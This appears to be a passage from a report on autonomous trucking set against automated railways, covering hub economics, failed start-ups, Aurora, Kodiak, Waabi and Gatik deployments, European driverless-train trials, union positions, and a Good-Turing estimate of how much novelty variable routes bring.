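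Hubs also cost money, because each one adds a stop, a change of tractor and usually a detour. If a driverless truck saves s dollars a mile and each of two hubs adds c dollars, the highway leg has to be longer than 2c/s miles to save money overall. If the truck saves 35 cents a mile (15 cents on labour and 20 cents from spreading its price over more miles) and each hub adds $75, the break-even distance is about 430 miles. Dallas to Houston, at 240 miles, would lose money, while Fort Worth to Phoenix would save about $200 a load. These costs are only illustrative, but they show why short highway routes are attractive mainly if the truck can drive all the way to the customer.

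Weather also limits the use of transfer hubs. Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav estimated in 2022 that hubs could affect up to 94 percent of American long-haul driving hours if the trucks could operate in all weather. If the trucks ran only in the southern states, where most companies were testing, the figure fell to 10 percent.

### The failures of the early 2020s

Investors had heard many of these arguments before. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. Paxton argues that people underestimated how hard highway driving is to automate because human drivers find it easy. A fully loaded American truck at 65 mph has about 120 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph, so even a very rare mistake may be unacceptable.

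Starsky Robotics, in San Francisco, tried to simplify the problem by having its trucks drive themselves only on the highway, while remote drivers in an office steered them through the streets at either end. In June 2019 one of them drove 9.4 miles on a Florida toll road with nobody aboard, but the company had closed by the following March. In *The End of Starsky Robotics*, its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher wrote that machine learning had not lived up to its promise, because systems improved quickly at first and then ever more slowly as only rare situations remained. Investors also gave the company little credit for its safety work, preferring new features they could see in a demonstration.

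Embark, which planned to use transfer hubs, was valued at about $5 billion when it went public in late 2021. In March 2023 it laid off most of its staff. Alex Rodrigues, its co-founder and chief executive, told them that investors had turned against companies without revenue just as delays at truck manufacturers were pushing back commercial service. The software company Applied Intuition bought what was left of the company for $71 million.

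Locomation, in Pittsburgh, came closest to the railway's approach. A human drove the lead truck, and a second truck followed automatically. At first the second truck's own driver would rest in the cab, and later the truck was planned to run with nobody in it. The leader would do much of the watching for both trucks. Locomation closed in early 2023, when funding for such companies had become scarce.

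TuSimple had gone further than any of them. In December 2021 one of its trucks drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night with nobody aboard. Four months later another truck, with a safety driver aboard, veered into a concrete barrier in Arizona because its computer carried out a steering command that was more than two minutes old. TuSimple blamed the people in the cab for restarting the system incorrectly, but that doesn't explain why the software executed an expired command. In October 2022 the board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, during an inquiry into the company's dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up. Hou denied wrongdoing. TuSimple wound down its American operations at the end of 2023. When it left the Nasdaq soon afterwards, it blamed higher interest rates and said investors had lost enthusiasm for companies that did not yet have a commercial product.

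A lack of money is a less likely explanation for Waymo's withdrawal, because Google's parent company owns it. In July 2023, Waymo's chief executives postponed most of its trucking work to concentrate on robotaxis, which they thought could become a business sooner. They said Waymo's progress in highway driving could still benefit trucks later. Uber had closed its own truck programme in 2018.

Seltz-Axmacher and Rodrigues were describing parts of the same problem, though founders have an obvious reason to blame the markets instead of their technology. Solving the rare cases and building the backup hardware took years longer than expected, and companies with almost no sales could not last that long once they could no longer raise money. Aurora has lasted because it has far more money. It still lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, according to Transport Topics'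 *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). CFi.CN reports that operations used $225 million in cash that quarter and that Aurora had almost $1.2 billion left, enough for a little over five quarters at that rate.

### Aurora and Waabi: extending one system

In May 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. After about two weeks, it put an observer back in the cab at the request of Paccar, which had made the trucks. Trucking Dive attributes the request to Paccar's concern about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its system did not need an observer. The observer was not supposed to drive, unlike a safety driver, who supervises the system and takes over when necessary.

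Aurora continued to call these trips driverless. Aurora (2025) announced that it had driven 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June and had started driving at night with a fleet of three trucks. The later totals come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the spring letter, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*.

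| Date | Driverless miles since launch |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 |
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 |
| June 2026 | about 440,000 |

Aurora's total driverless mileage grew by roughly 40,000 miles a month in the first half of 2026, with little sign of acceleration. Two or three trucks could cover that distance if each drove as many miles a month as those working for Werner. Aurora described the period as a deliberate transition while it prepared new vehicles. By the end of April, its trucks had covered more than 5.3 million commercial miles in all, about 93 percent of them with a human supervising.

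The 440,000 miles show that the system can drive long distances without help, but someone sat in the driver's seat for most of them, so they are weaker evidence of how it copes when nobody is there. Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to its system, which does not rule out collisions attributed to other causes. The distance is also small by railway standards. Aurora's trucks covered about 700,000 kilometres in 14 months, while AutoHaul's trains had run over 4.5 million kilometres about a year after the first one ran unattended.

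The second-generation trucks, launched on 22 July 2026, no longer carry an observer. Aurora bought them from another manufacturer, International, and had the engineering company Roush fit the driving system. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that they need nobody in the cab, though a roadside-assistance specialist may ride in the back seat on longer routes to handle problems such as a burst tyre. Aurora told the magazine that these specialists neither drive nor monitor the system's performance, but a carrier that has to send one along still needs some labour for the trip.

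A week later Aurora had 25 trucks operating, and only a handful were the new model. It planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its own automated trucks. Volvo, which also carries freight with Aurora's system, plans to start driverless service with its own factory-built trucks in early 2027.

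#### How far the routes extend

Aurora's ten driverless routes connect five pairs of cities, with each direction counted separately: Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix and Fort Worth–Phoenix. The last pair combines the two before it, so all ten routes lie on three stretches of highway totaling about 1,700 miles. That is longer than AutoHaul's network, which has about 1,230 miles of track, but less than 4 percent of the length of America's interstates.

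By this report's definitions, these are fixed routes on open roads. Aurora surveys and validates each route before running driverless trucks on it, and the trucks then drive it repeatedly. No company yet offers a driverless version of ordinary long-haul service, in which a driver can take a load to almost any address in the country.

Aurora's best evidence that its system can learn to handle variable routes is how quickly it adds new ones. Aurora spent years preparing Dallas–Houston, but then validated Dallas–Laredo in both directions within six weeks of its first supervised automated runs on that road. This suggests that most of what the system learned on the first highway carried over to the second. However, both roads are interstates in Texas with similar rules and weather, and Aurora still needed six weeks before it was willing to remove the supervision. That is quick for a company opening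 a regular service, but much too slow for a carrier that learns its destinations the night before.

The last few miles may take more work to automate than the highway. Aurora's trucks already drive seven miles of surface streets to and from the highway in Houston. In May 2026 the company was testing weigh-station visits and truck-stop fuelling under supervision, preparing to operate in customers' yards, and adding the ability to change route during a trip. It expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customers' own sites. Such runs would avoid the cost of transfer hubs, but the software would have to handle the awkward low-speed driving that people do under the hub model.

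Aurora also wants to expand to the Pacific coast. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first permits to test automated trucks to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a federal plan to help automated vehicles move beyond limited deployments.

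#### Waabi's bet on generality

Waabi makes an even stronger claim for a general driver. It trains an AI system largely in simulation, where the system can practise situations that might take years to occur on a real road. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, who previously led research at Uber's self-driving division, argues that a system able to reason about unfamiliar situations should need less data from each new road or vehicle. The company has also agreed to put its system into robotaxis for Uber, which would test that idea on a very different kind of driving.

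Waabi has done much less on the road than Aurora so far. In October 2026 Waabi and Volvo began carrying commercial freight between Dallas and Houston for Warp, a freight network that combines goods from several customers in one truck. The trucks go to other companies' facilities without using a transfer hub, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026), and an observer sits in the driver's seat. Waabi had aimed to run without anyone aboard in 2025. Its claim to need less preparation for each route will remain largely untested in commercial service until it opens more routes.

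### Gatik and Kodiak: starting with limited routes

Gatik chose a part of the supply chain where fixed routes are normal. Large retailers send goods from the same warehouses to the same shops many times a week, and they increasingly want small, frequent deliveries. The truck can load at one of the retailer's docks and unload at another, so nobody needs a transfer hub. Engineers can also study every turn and choose a route that avoids the hardest ones. A 26,000-pound box truck at 35 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy of a fully loaded highway truck at 65 mph, so a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic.

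Gatik removed the driver in 2021 on a seven-mile route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, and in 2022 did the same for the grocer Loblaw near Toronto. The company needed several more years to expand driverless service beyond a few trucks. In January 2026 it announced that it had completed 60,000 driverless orders for large retailers since the middle of 2025, with nobody in the vehicles, and had signed contracts worth $600 million. Its routes now include highways as well as city streets, and its markets include Texas, Arkansas and Arizona. Gatik counts orders, and one truckload may contain many of them, while Aurora counts miles, so the two records can't be compared directly.

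Trucks on short routes have far fewer miles over which to recover the cost of the driving system. A truck that makes ten seven-mile trips a day covers about 25,000 miles a year, roughly an eighth of what Aurora expects from a highway truck. Retailers may accept a higher price per mile because human drivers on these routes spend much of their shifts waiting at docks, but Gatik still has to add new routes cheaply to grow.

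Since December 2024, Kodiak's system has driven trucks for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand for hydraulic fracturing in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico. By the end of June 2026, Atlas had 35 trucks equipped with the system, which had logged more than 40,000 paid hours, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Nobody rides in the cab. The private roads have less traffic than a highway and the trucks travel more slowly, but dust is common and there may be no lane markings to follow. The trips also vary, because drilling crews move on when they finish a well and the trucks have to deliver sand to the new site.

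Kodiak's oilfield work, which Paxton describes as a retreat from the highway, gave the company paying driverless work while it prepared for faster roads. Kodiak has carried freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019, covering more than 3.5 million automated miles on that route alone. In August 2026 it began daily practice runs with the hardware and software it intends to use without a driver. It reports that the trucks have completed deliveries, including the streets at each end, without the observer taking control. At the end of that month, Kodiak judged its highway safety case 93 percent complete.

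Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the company as nearing its highway debut. Kodiak already has customers. In October it began automated runs between Dallas and Laredo with the carrier Charger USA (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*), and DTL Transport agreed to deploy 75 driverless trucks.

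At the start of December 2026, the companies' arrangements were as follows:

| Operation | Roads | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, second-generation trucks | Highways in the southern US | Nobody in the driver's seat; sometimes a roadside specialist in the back |
| Volvo trucks with Aurora's system | Texas highways | A person, with driverless service planned for early 2027 |
| Waabi and Volvo | Dallas–Houston and customers' sites | An observer in the driver's seat |
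| Kodiak, highway freight | Dallas–Houston and Dallas–Laredo | A person, with driverless Dallas–Houston service planned by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak for Atlas | Oilfield roads | Nobody |
| Gatik, driverless routes | Repeated routes between warehouses and shops | Nobody |

More than 18 months of driverless work in the oilfield did not make Kodiak's trucks ready for the interstate. The company still had to practise at highway speed on the road it meant to use. Aurora's six weeks on the Laredo route suggest that experience carries over more readily between similar highways. Starting with limited routes can bring in revenue and teach a company how to run trucks without drivers, but Kodiak's experience suggests that a developer that wants long-haul freight still has to do much of the difficult work on the highway.

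## The case for keeping people aboard or using the railway

Main-line railways have had rails, signals and central control for more than a century, and nearly all their trains still carry drivers. Sceptics of driverless trucks see this as a warning, because a truck on an interstate has none of those advantages. They regard metros as too sheltered to count as a precedent and AutoHaul as a special case, since one company runs it through nearly empty country. Some of them want a person to stay in the cab of every truck. Others would put long-haul freight on trains, where a crew of two can already move hundreds of truckloads.

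The strength of this argument depends on why trains still have drivers. If machines can't handle an open railway, self-driving trucks are likely to have at least as much trouble. The precedent is much weaker evidence about trucks if the obstacle is instead long braking distances or the small savings from removing a crew.

### What the driver still does

Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, list what separates a regional line from a metro: ageing equipment, freight and passenger trains on the same track, no fence, and frequent unprotected level crossings. The United States has more than 200,000 level crossings, where trains hit vehicles or people about 2,000 times a year.

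People also walk on the track, and trees and rocks fall on it. At full speed, a driver who sees an obstruction usually can't stop in time, but can sound the horn, start braking and ask the signaller to hold other trains. Sometimes the driver can't do even that. In 2020 a passenger train derailed at Carmont, in Scotland, after hitting debris that heavy rain had washed out of a faulty drain, killing three people, including the driver. *Insights from Railway Professionals* cites it as an accident that those aboard could hardly have been expected to prevent.

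Drivers are more useful for reading signals. Harb, Rébéna and colleagues (2020) published *FRSign*, a set of more than 100,000 images of six types of French signal, for training software to recognise them. One type can show up to 18 combinations of steady and flashing lights. Other countries have their own signals, so software trained in France would need retraining elsewhere. It would also have to work in fog and recognise signals early enough for the train to stop, which takes a ten-car passenger train about 500 metres from 100 km/h. Harb and colleagues conclude that running on rails doesn't reduce the problem to a simple version of the one for cars, and that developers can't just transfer solutions from one to the other. A railway can avoid the need to read signals by sending the movement authority to the cab by radio, but it then has to equip both the track and the trains.

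Running trains without drivers is difficult when the trains differ in age and ownership. A metro operator can replace a line's whole fleet, while a driverless main-line train has to share the track with other trains. In *Integration automatisierter Eisenbahnfahrzeuge in die derzeitige Betriebsführung*, Morast and Niessen (2021) consider railways well suited to automation because the track guides the train, but warn that driverless vehicles can't simply replace conventional ones. Most European freight wagons have no power or data connection, so workers still couple them by hand and walk along the train to check the brakes.

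Handling breakdowns is even harder to automate. When a two-mile American freight train makes an emergency stop, the conductor may have to walk back to find a burst air hose or a broken coupling. When a signal fails, the signaller can authorise the driver to pass it slowly, ready to stop before any obstruction. Crews also apply handbrakes and lead passengers to safety. Rio Tinto has response teams for this kind of work, but a national railway would need them across a far larger network.

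### What railway researchers have found

Some railway staff doubt that the industry is ready for driverless trains. *Insights from Railway Professionals* reports video interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with eight people in Britain who were drivers or had worked closely with them. Some now worked in training, route design or union safety. The interviewees had little desire to see drivers removed, but they welcomed equipment that would help a driver, such as a display that makes signals easier to read.

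Two of them explained that a car driver can react to signals as they appear, while a train driver has to know the position of every signal and level crossing kilometres in advance. Learning a new route can take weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam, and a driver's first route typically takes 13 to 18 months.

The researchers recruited a small number of participants through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, and those participants have an interest in the outcome. The study is good evidence of what drivers need to know but weak evidence of whether a machine could hold the same information. A digital map can store the position of every signal, which drivers spend months in a cab learning.

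H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, tried to put some of this route knowledge into software. They divide a journey into states, such as cruising or slowing down, and use "milestones" for the events that move the train from one state to another. The sight of a platform edge, for example, ends cruising and begins the approach to a station. Within each state, the program predicts how the driver will next set the power and brakes by choosing the input I with the highest value of

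P(I) × ∏ P(o | I)^w

Here P(I) is the general probability of that input, and P(o | I) is the probability of an observation o, such as the current speed, when the driver makes that input. The program multiplies together the terms for all the observations, and w is the weight it gives each one in the current state. If every weight is 1, this is the standard naive Bayes method. While the train is cruising, speed and the speed limit each get a weight of 1.5, which makes them count for more, and the limit set by the signal gets a weight of 0, which removes it.

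The researchers collected data from 25 simulated runs of one route into Newcastle, and a railway professional who knew the route helped set the weights. For cruising, the weighted method was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 75 percent for naive Bayes. Adding the driver's previous inputs raised the figure to about 90 percent. The researchers argue that railway automation must be specific to a route, just as drivers must learn each route before working on it.

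The experiment only modestly supports that argument. It covered a single route, with weights tuned to give the best results on that route, and the simulator supplied the train's exact position. The researchers did not test whether a general system would fail on an unfamiliar line.

They also ran a small test of computer vision. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away at 125 mph. Software trained on a public railway dataset failed to detect green signals in photographs taken from 400 metres. But the dataset's makers had concentrated on obstacles and track, so the failure may be due more to a shortage of suitable training images than to a limit on what cameras can do.

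Harb and colleagues, some of whom worked for the French national railway SNCF or the train maker Alstom, were more hopeful. They accepted that automating trains is less complex than automating cars, and reported in 2020 that SNCF expected fully automatic trains within five years. Those five years have passed, but driverless main-line trains in Europe are still at the trial stage.

### The latest European trials

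Europe's Rail aims to make fully driverless main-line trains possible by 2030. One of the most detailed accounts of progress, *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), describes 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands in the summer of 2025. The train covered about 392 kilometres without passengers, at up to 125 km/h, on a busy line with three level crossings. It could couple to another train and shut itself down. A safety driver and two other staff rode along, and the driver sometimes had to take over, for instance when the system lost its position or couldn't resume after a station stop.

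The cameras the train used while moving could consistently detect a person about 50 metres away. The team estimated the train's stopping distance, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 1.1 m/s². The last row applies the same calculation to the line's top speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |
| 125 km/h | about 580 m |

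At more than 34 km/h, the train could not have stopped in time for a person it first detected 50 metres away. The team placed test obstacles only in shunting yards, where the train ran at no more than 20 km/h and a mannequin in a reflective vest represented a person. On the main line, the train still depended on signals, crossing barriers and the safety driver. The team also chose not to test equipment failures or emergencies, so the trial left out much of a driver's job.

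The Czech signalling company AŽD has fitted a railcar called EDITA with cameras, lasers and satellite navigation, and runs it on a 24-kilometre rural line that the company owns. AŽD reports that EDITA travelled more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025 without a software fault. It stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare and a doe. According to Digital Journal, Czech law still requires a driver to supervise. Stopping for a hare does little harm on a quiet branch line, but on a busy line it could delay every train behind.

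Germany's AutomatedTrain project ended in September 2026 after three years and about €42 million of government funding. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's Siemens train ran without a driver between a siding and a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. On Stuttgart's public suburban network, obstacle detection ran only in "shadow mode", in which the software processes sensor data but does not control the train. In Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure, Marc Ludwig, says the project demonstrates that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible", but the tests were narrower than that suggests.

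Self-driving trains are being tested for freight too. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, mentions trials in Dutch freight yards and on the Betuweroute, a freight line between Rotterdam and Germany.

The largest firm plan is in Copenhagen. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) reports an agreement for 226 driverless suburban trains, with full driverless operation due in 2033. But the S-bane doesn't share its tracks with freight or long-distance trains, so in this respect it is closer to a metro than to most main lines.

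Truck developers can reply that long braking distances, one of the railway's worst problems, are much less serious for them. Machine perception has also advanced further on roads than on railways. By the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly on city streets, where they meet far more people and vehicles than a train does. Sceptics can answer that robotaxis are much lighter than trucks and drove most of those miles at lower speeds. Even so, the railways' lack of success so far is weak evidence that machines can't drive in an open environment.

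### How much of the delay is about money?

Railways also have less to gain from driverless operation than trucking does. Suppose a train with a crew of two carries 10,000 tonnes for 600 miles, about the distance from Fort Worth to El Paso, and a truck with one driver carries 20 tonnes the same distance. The speeds and labour costs below are illustrative.

| | Freight train | Truck |
|---|---|---|
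| Average speed | 25 mph | 60 mph |
| Journey time | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| Labour cost | $3,600 (two people at $75 an hour) | $600 ($1 a mile) |
| Labour cost per tonne | $0.36 | $30 |
| Labour cost per hour of running | $150 | $60 |

Labour costs more than 80 times as much per tonne by truck as by rail. Even if lighter loads, waiting time and relief crews raised the rail figure tenfold, to $3.60, it would be about an eighth of the truck figure. A customer would care about saving $30 a tonne but would barely notice 36 cents. In *A Driverless Future for Freight?*, Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises transport companies, also expects trucking to benefit more than rail from going driverless.

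However, railways pay for automation by equipping locomotives and track, not by the tonne carried, and the table's last row shows that removing the crew would save more per hour on a train than on a truck. The difficulty is recovering the cost of development and conversion. The large American railways have roughly 24,000 locomotives, while a truck developer can hope to sell the same software for a large share of the country's millions of heavy trucks. Flamm (2018), in *Automatisierung Bahn*, calls the investment needed to convert existing lines extremely high and notes that most automated lines were built new.

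Crew savings also don't predict which railways automate. Rio Tinto automated its ore trains even though each enormous train had only one driver, so it saved very little per tonne in wages. Small regional trains still have drivers, even though each driver may serve only a few dozen passengers, which makes labour a large part of the cost of each trip. Metro and suburban trains each need one driver on similar pay and differ mainly in control of the track, but only metros have gone driverless in any number.

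Low savings, along with rules and union agreements on crew size, therefore probably explain much of why American freight railways have been in no hurry to automate. Low savings explain much less of the delay in Europe, where a shortage of drivers gives operators good reason to automate and they have spent years trying.

### The unions' case for people aboard

The Teamsters, a union of about 1.3 million members that represents many American truck drivers, want a trained person in every heavy automated truck and are suing to overturn California's new rules. They argue that an 80,000-pound vehicle is too dangerous to leave to software, and that drivers also notice a shifting load, deal with the police and help at accidents. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which speaks for small trucking businesses, has pressed for a requirement that developers publish their safety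 data. Its members have already had automatic emergency brakes come on for no good reason, and it doubts that more complex systems will be as reliable as their makers promise.

Developers reply that human drivers get tired and distracted, and that people who only monitor a vehicle make poor backups. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Requiring an alert person in the cab would also bring back the rest breaks that driverless trucks are meant to avoid.

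The unions have a stronger argument about the work that isn't driving. Aurora itself sends a roadside specialist on some of its longer trips. That supports having help available, but not necessarily in every truck, since a mechanic can often drive to a highway breakdown.

The dispute is also about jobs. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that automation could threaten about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs in the United States. He expected new local jobs to appear at transfer hubs, but warned that many could be badly paid, as hauling containers from ports often is. Developers say that carriers struggle to find long-haul drivers and that local work lets people sleep at home. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, has said that people who drive trucks today will be able to retire as truck drivers.

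OOIDA denies that there is a general driver shortage. It says carriers lose drivers because pay and conditions are poor, and large truckload fleets have often replaced the equivalent of most of their drivers each year. With that much turnover, a carrier could reduce its workforce by hiring fewer people. This might spare many current drivers from dismissal, as Urmson suggests, but it would leave fewer long-haul jobs for people who want them later.

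American rail unions want to keep both an engineer and a conductor in the cab. They say the conductor can handle radio messages and double-check signals while the engineer drives, and can inspect a stopped train or uncouple it at a level crossing to let an ambulance through. They often point to Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train rolled into the town in 2013 and killed 47 people. Its lone engineer had left it for the night with too few handbrakes applied. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

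The railways answer that no good data show that two-person crews are safer, that automatic train protection now catches many of the mistakes a conductor might have caught, and that many European freight trains run with one driver. Truck developers add that a broken-down truck is much easier to reach and move than a two-mile train on a single track. The practical case for having someone aboard is therefore stronger for trains than for trucks.

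### Moving the freight to rail

Supporters of rail freight think railways have already solved the problem that developers of self-driving trucks are working on. SupplyChainBrain's *What Now for Self-Driving Trucks?* argues that trains do what the transfer-hub model promises, carrying goods between distant terminals with very few people. Its prediction that driverless trucks would not arrive soon was wrong, but the argument for rail doesn't depend on it. American railways move a ton of freight nearly 500 miles on a gallon of fuel, according to SupplyChainBrain. By the same measure, a truck that carries 20 tons and gets 7 miles to the gallon moves a ton 140 miles, and removing the driver does little to change that.

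SupplyChainBrain also compares 893 railway deaths in 2021 with more than 4,000 deaths a year in truck accidents. Trucks carry more freight than trains in the United States, measured in ton-miles, but far less than four times as much. The comparison therefore favours rail, even though the railway figure covers more than freight trains.

The trucking industry usually replies that few customers have direct access to a railway. A truck has to bring the container to a terminal, where a crane lifts it onto the train, and the steps are reversed at the other end. As with transfer hubs, the saving from going by rail has to cover the extra cost at both ends. With illustrative costs of $2.25 a mile by truck, $1 a mile by rail and $450 at each end, the break-even distance is 720 miles.

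Driverless trucks would raise the break-even distance to 1,000 miles if they saved 35 cents a mile. Dallas to Houston, at 240 miles, is too short for rail to compete with either ordinary or driverless trucks. Shipping freight from Fort Worth to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles, would cost $350 less by rail than by ordinary truck, but the same as by a driverless truck that went directly to the customer. If driverless trucks succeed, they could therefore take freight from the railways, and Oliver Wyman suggests that railways might have little choice but to automate too.

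Timing is an obstacle as well as cost. Customers care about when their goods will arrive, and in April 2022 American regulators ordered the four largest railways to produce plans for improving their service. SupplyChainBrain suggests nationalisation might be needed. The railways point out that they invest more than $20 billion a year of their own money.

Switzerland shows that a determined government can move freight to rail. Swiss voters backed the policy in 1994, and since 2001 the country has charged heavy trucks for each kilometre they drive. It also spent more than 20 billion francs on new rail routes through the Alps. Trains now carry around 70 percent of the freight that crosses the Swiss Alps, and the number of trucks crossing has fallen from 1.4 million in 2000 to under a million a year. But this freight travels long distances through a few mountain corridors, which suits trains.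 In Texas, goods move between thousands of scattered warehouses, so under a similar policy trucks would still make most of the short trips and carry goods to and from the railway on the long ones.

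## How much harder a variable route is

Most long-haul carriers need variable routes because those warehouses are scattered. A driver who delivers to Laredo on Monday may have to go to a small town in Arkansas on Wednesday, along roads that no truck in the fleet has used. Companies that run driverless freight on public highways have so far kept to fixed routes, which suggests that the variety of roads is the main obstacle.

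But unlike a train, a truck on an ordinary highway has to steer, may take a different route with every load, and drives in traffic that nobody controls. Some vehicles face only one or two of these difficulties, and their records help show which matters most.

### Choosing a path as well as a speed

A train can only choose how hard to accelerate or brake. Suppose its software plans six seconds ahead and picks one of five rates of acceleration for each second. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible plans. A truck that also picks one of five steering angles each second has 25⁶ possible plans, about 244 million. Planning software can handle this many because it can immediately discard most of them, such as those that leave the road.

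Other people's reactions are harder to handle. If a truck signals and edges towards the next lane, the driver there may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The best plan depends on what that driver will do, which depends on what the truck does. With four vehicles nearby and three plausible responses from each, the software has 81 combinations to consider. A train seldom faces this problem, because the signaller has already decided which train goes first.

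A truck, unlike a train, can also steer round an obstacle. Moving sideways by a distance w, with a sideways acceleration of a in one direction and then the other, takes 2√(w/a) seconds. For a lane 3.5 metres wide and a gentle 2 m/s², that is about 2.6 seconds, or 77 metres at 65 mph. A loaded truck needs 100 to 160 metres to stop, so it can sometimes steer round an obstacle that it could not avoid by braking. However, the next lane has to be empty, so this option depends on the other traffic.

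### What fixing the route removes

Some of the situations a truck meets belong to a particular place, while others can happen on any road:

| Tied to a place | Possible anywhere |
|---|---|
| A short entry ramp | A ladder or a strip of tyre in the lane |
| A hill that hides a queue | Heavy rain, fog or ice |
| An unusual sign | A driver who swerves or brakes for no clear reason |
| A junction with a tight turn | A crash scene where police are waving traffic through |

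A fixed route removes much of the difficulty in the left-hand column. Engineers can visit every ramp and junction and plan which lane the truck should use and where it should slow for a hill. They can do little about the difficulties in the right-hand column, because something unexpected, such as a ladder falling off a van, can happen even on a road the truck has driven many times.

The division isn't exact. Fog tends to gather in the same valleys, and people make more last-second lane changes at busy exits, so knowing the route helps an engineer expect some of these events.

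Roadworks are tied to a place, but they are temporary. Suppose each ten-mile stretch of a 240-mile route has a 5 percent chance of new roadworks in any week. The chance that at least one of the 24 stretches gets new roadworks that week is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent, so a truck can't rely on its map alone even on a fixed route.

Repetition does help with roadworks in another way. If 20 trucks use a highway every day, the first to reach a closed lane can report it to the rest before they arrive. On a road the fleet uses once a month, the map may be a month out of date.

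### Estimating what is still unseen

Developers would like to know how much they have not yet encountered. Statisticians have a simple method for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing. If n is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly

N₁ / n

For example, if a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and eight species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 8 percent. When some types have appeared only once, there are probably other rare types that haven't appeared at all.

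To prove this, suppose a type has probability p. The chance that it is absent from n observations and then appears in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 observations is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because that appearance could come at any of n + 1 points. Dividing by n + 1 gives the first expression. Adding up all the types gives an exact result for averages, which *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in machine learning, presents in this form. In practice people divide by n because they have only n observations, and the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017).

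#### One route or ten

Suppose a company can afford 1,000 test runs. It could do them all on one route, or do 100 on each of ten. The comparison needs some assumptions, which are only illustrative:

- Each run produces exactly one situation worth recording.
- Half of these situations are tied to the route, and half could have happened anywhere.
- Each route has 50 local situations of its own, all equally likely.
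- Another 500 situations can happen anywhere. They are also equally likely, and are the same on every route.
- The runs are independent of one another, and the roads don't change.

On average, the company would get these results:

| Test programme | Local situations seen once | "Anywhere" situations seen once | Chance that the next run is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs on one route | 0 | 184 | 18% |
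| 100 runs on each of ten routes | 185 | 184 | 37% |

With one route, the company has seen nearly every local situation many times, and anything new it meets is something that could happen on any route. With ten routes, it has learned just as much about things that can happen anywhere, because what it learns from a ladder in the road on one route applies on all of them. But it has met each local situation only about once, so the chance of meeting something new is twice as high as with one route.

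The 37 percent applies only to the same ten routes. On an eleventh route, every local situation would be new, and the chance of meeting something new would be 68 percent. Even if the company did 1,000 runs on each of the ten and almost nothing on those roads was new anymore, half of its first runs on the eleventh would still bring something new. This is the central problem with a variable route. The formula holds only if the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and it doesn't when a carrier accepts a load to an unfamiliar town.

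#### What the estimate leaves out

Real driving also violates the other assumptions. Ten runs on the same rainy day are not independent. Some situations occur far more often than others, and a long list of very rare ones would make novelty fall more slowly than in the example. Combining routes with different amounts of testing also needs care. *Forking* warns that pooling different contexts requires a model of how often each arises, and its own pooled estimates for text were about 6 to 14 percent too low. Even under ideal conditions, random error remains. It shrinks only as 1/√n according to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), so a company would need four times as many runs to halve it.

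The answer also depends on how finely engineers classify what they see. They will soon stop finding new types of object if they file everything in the road under "debris", but they may never stop if they count a mattress at dusk and a mattress at noon as different types.

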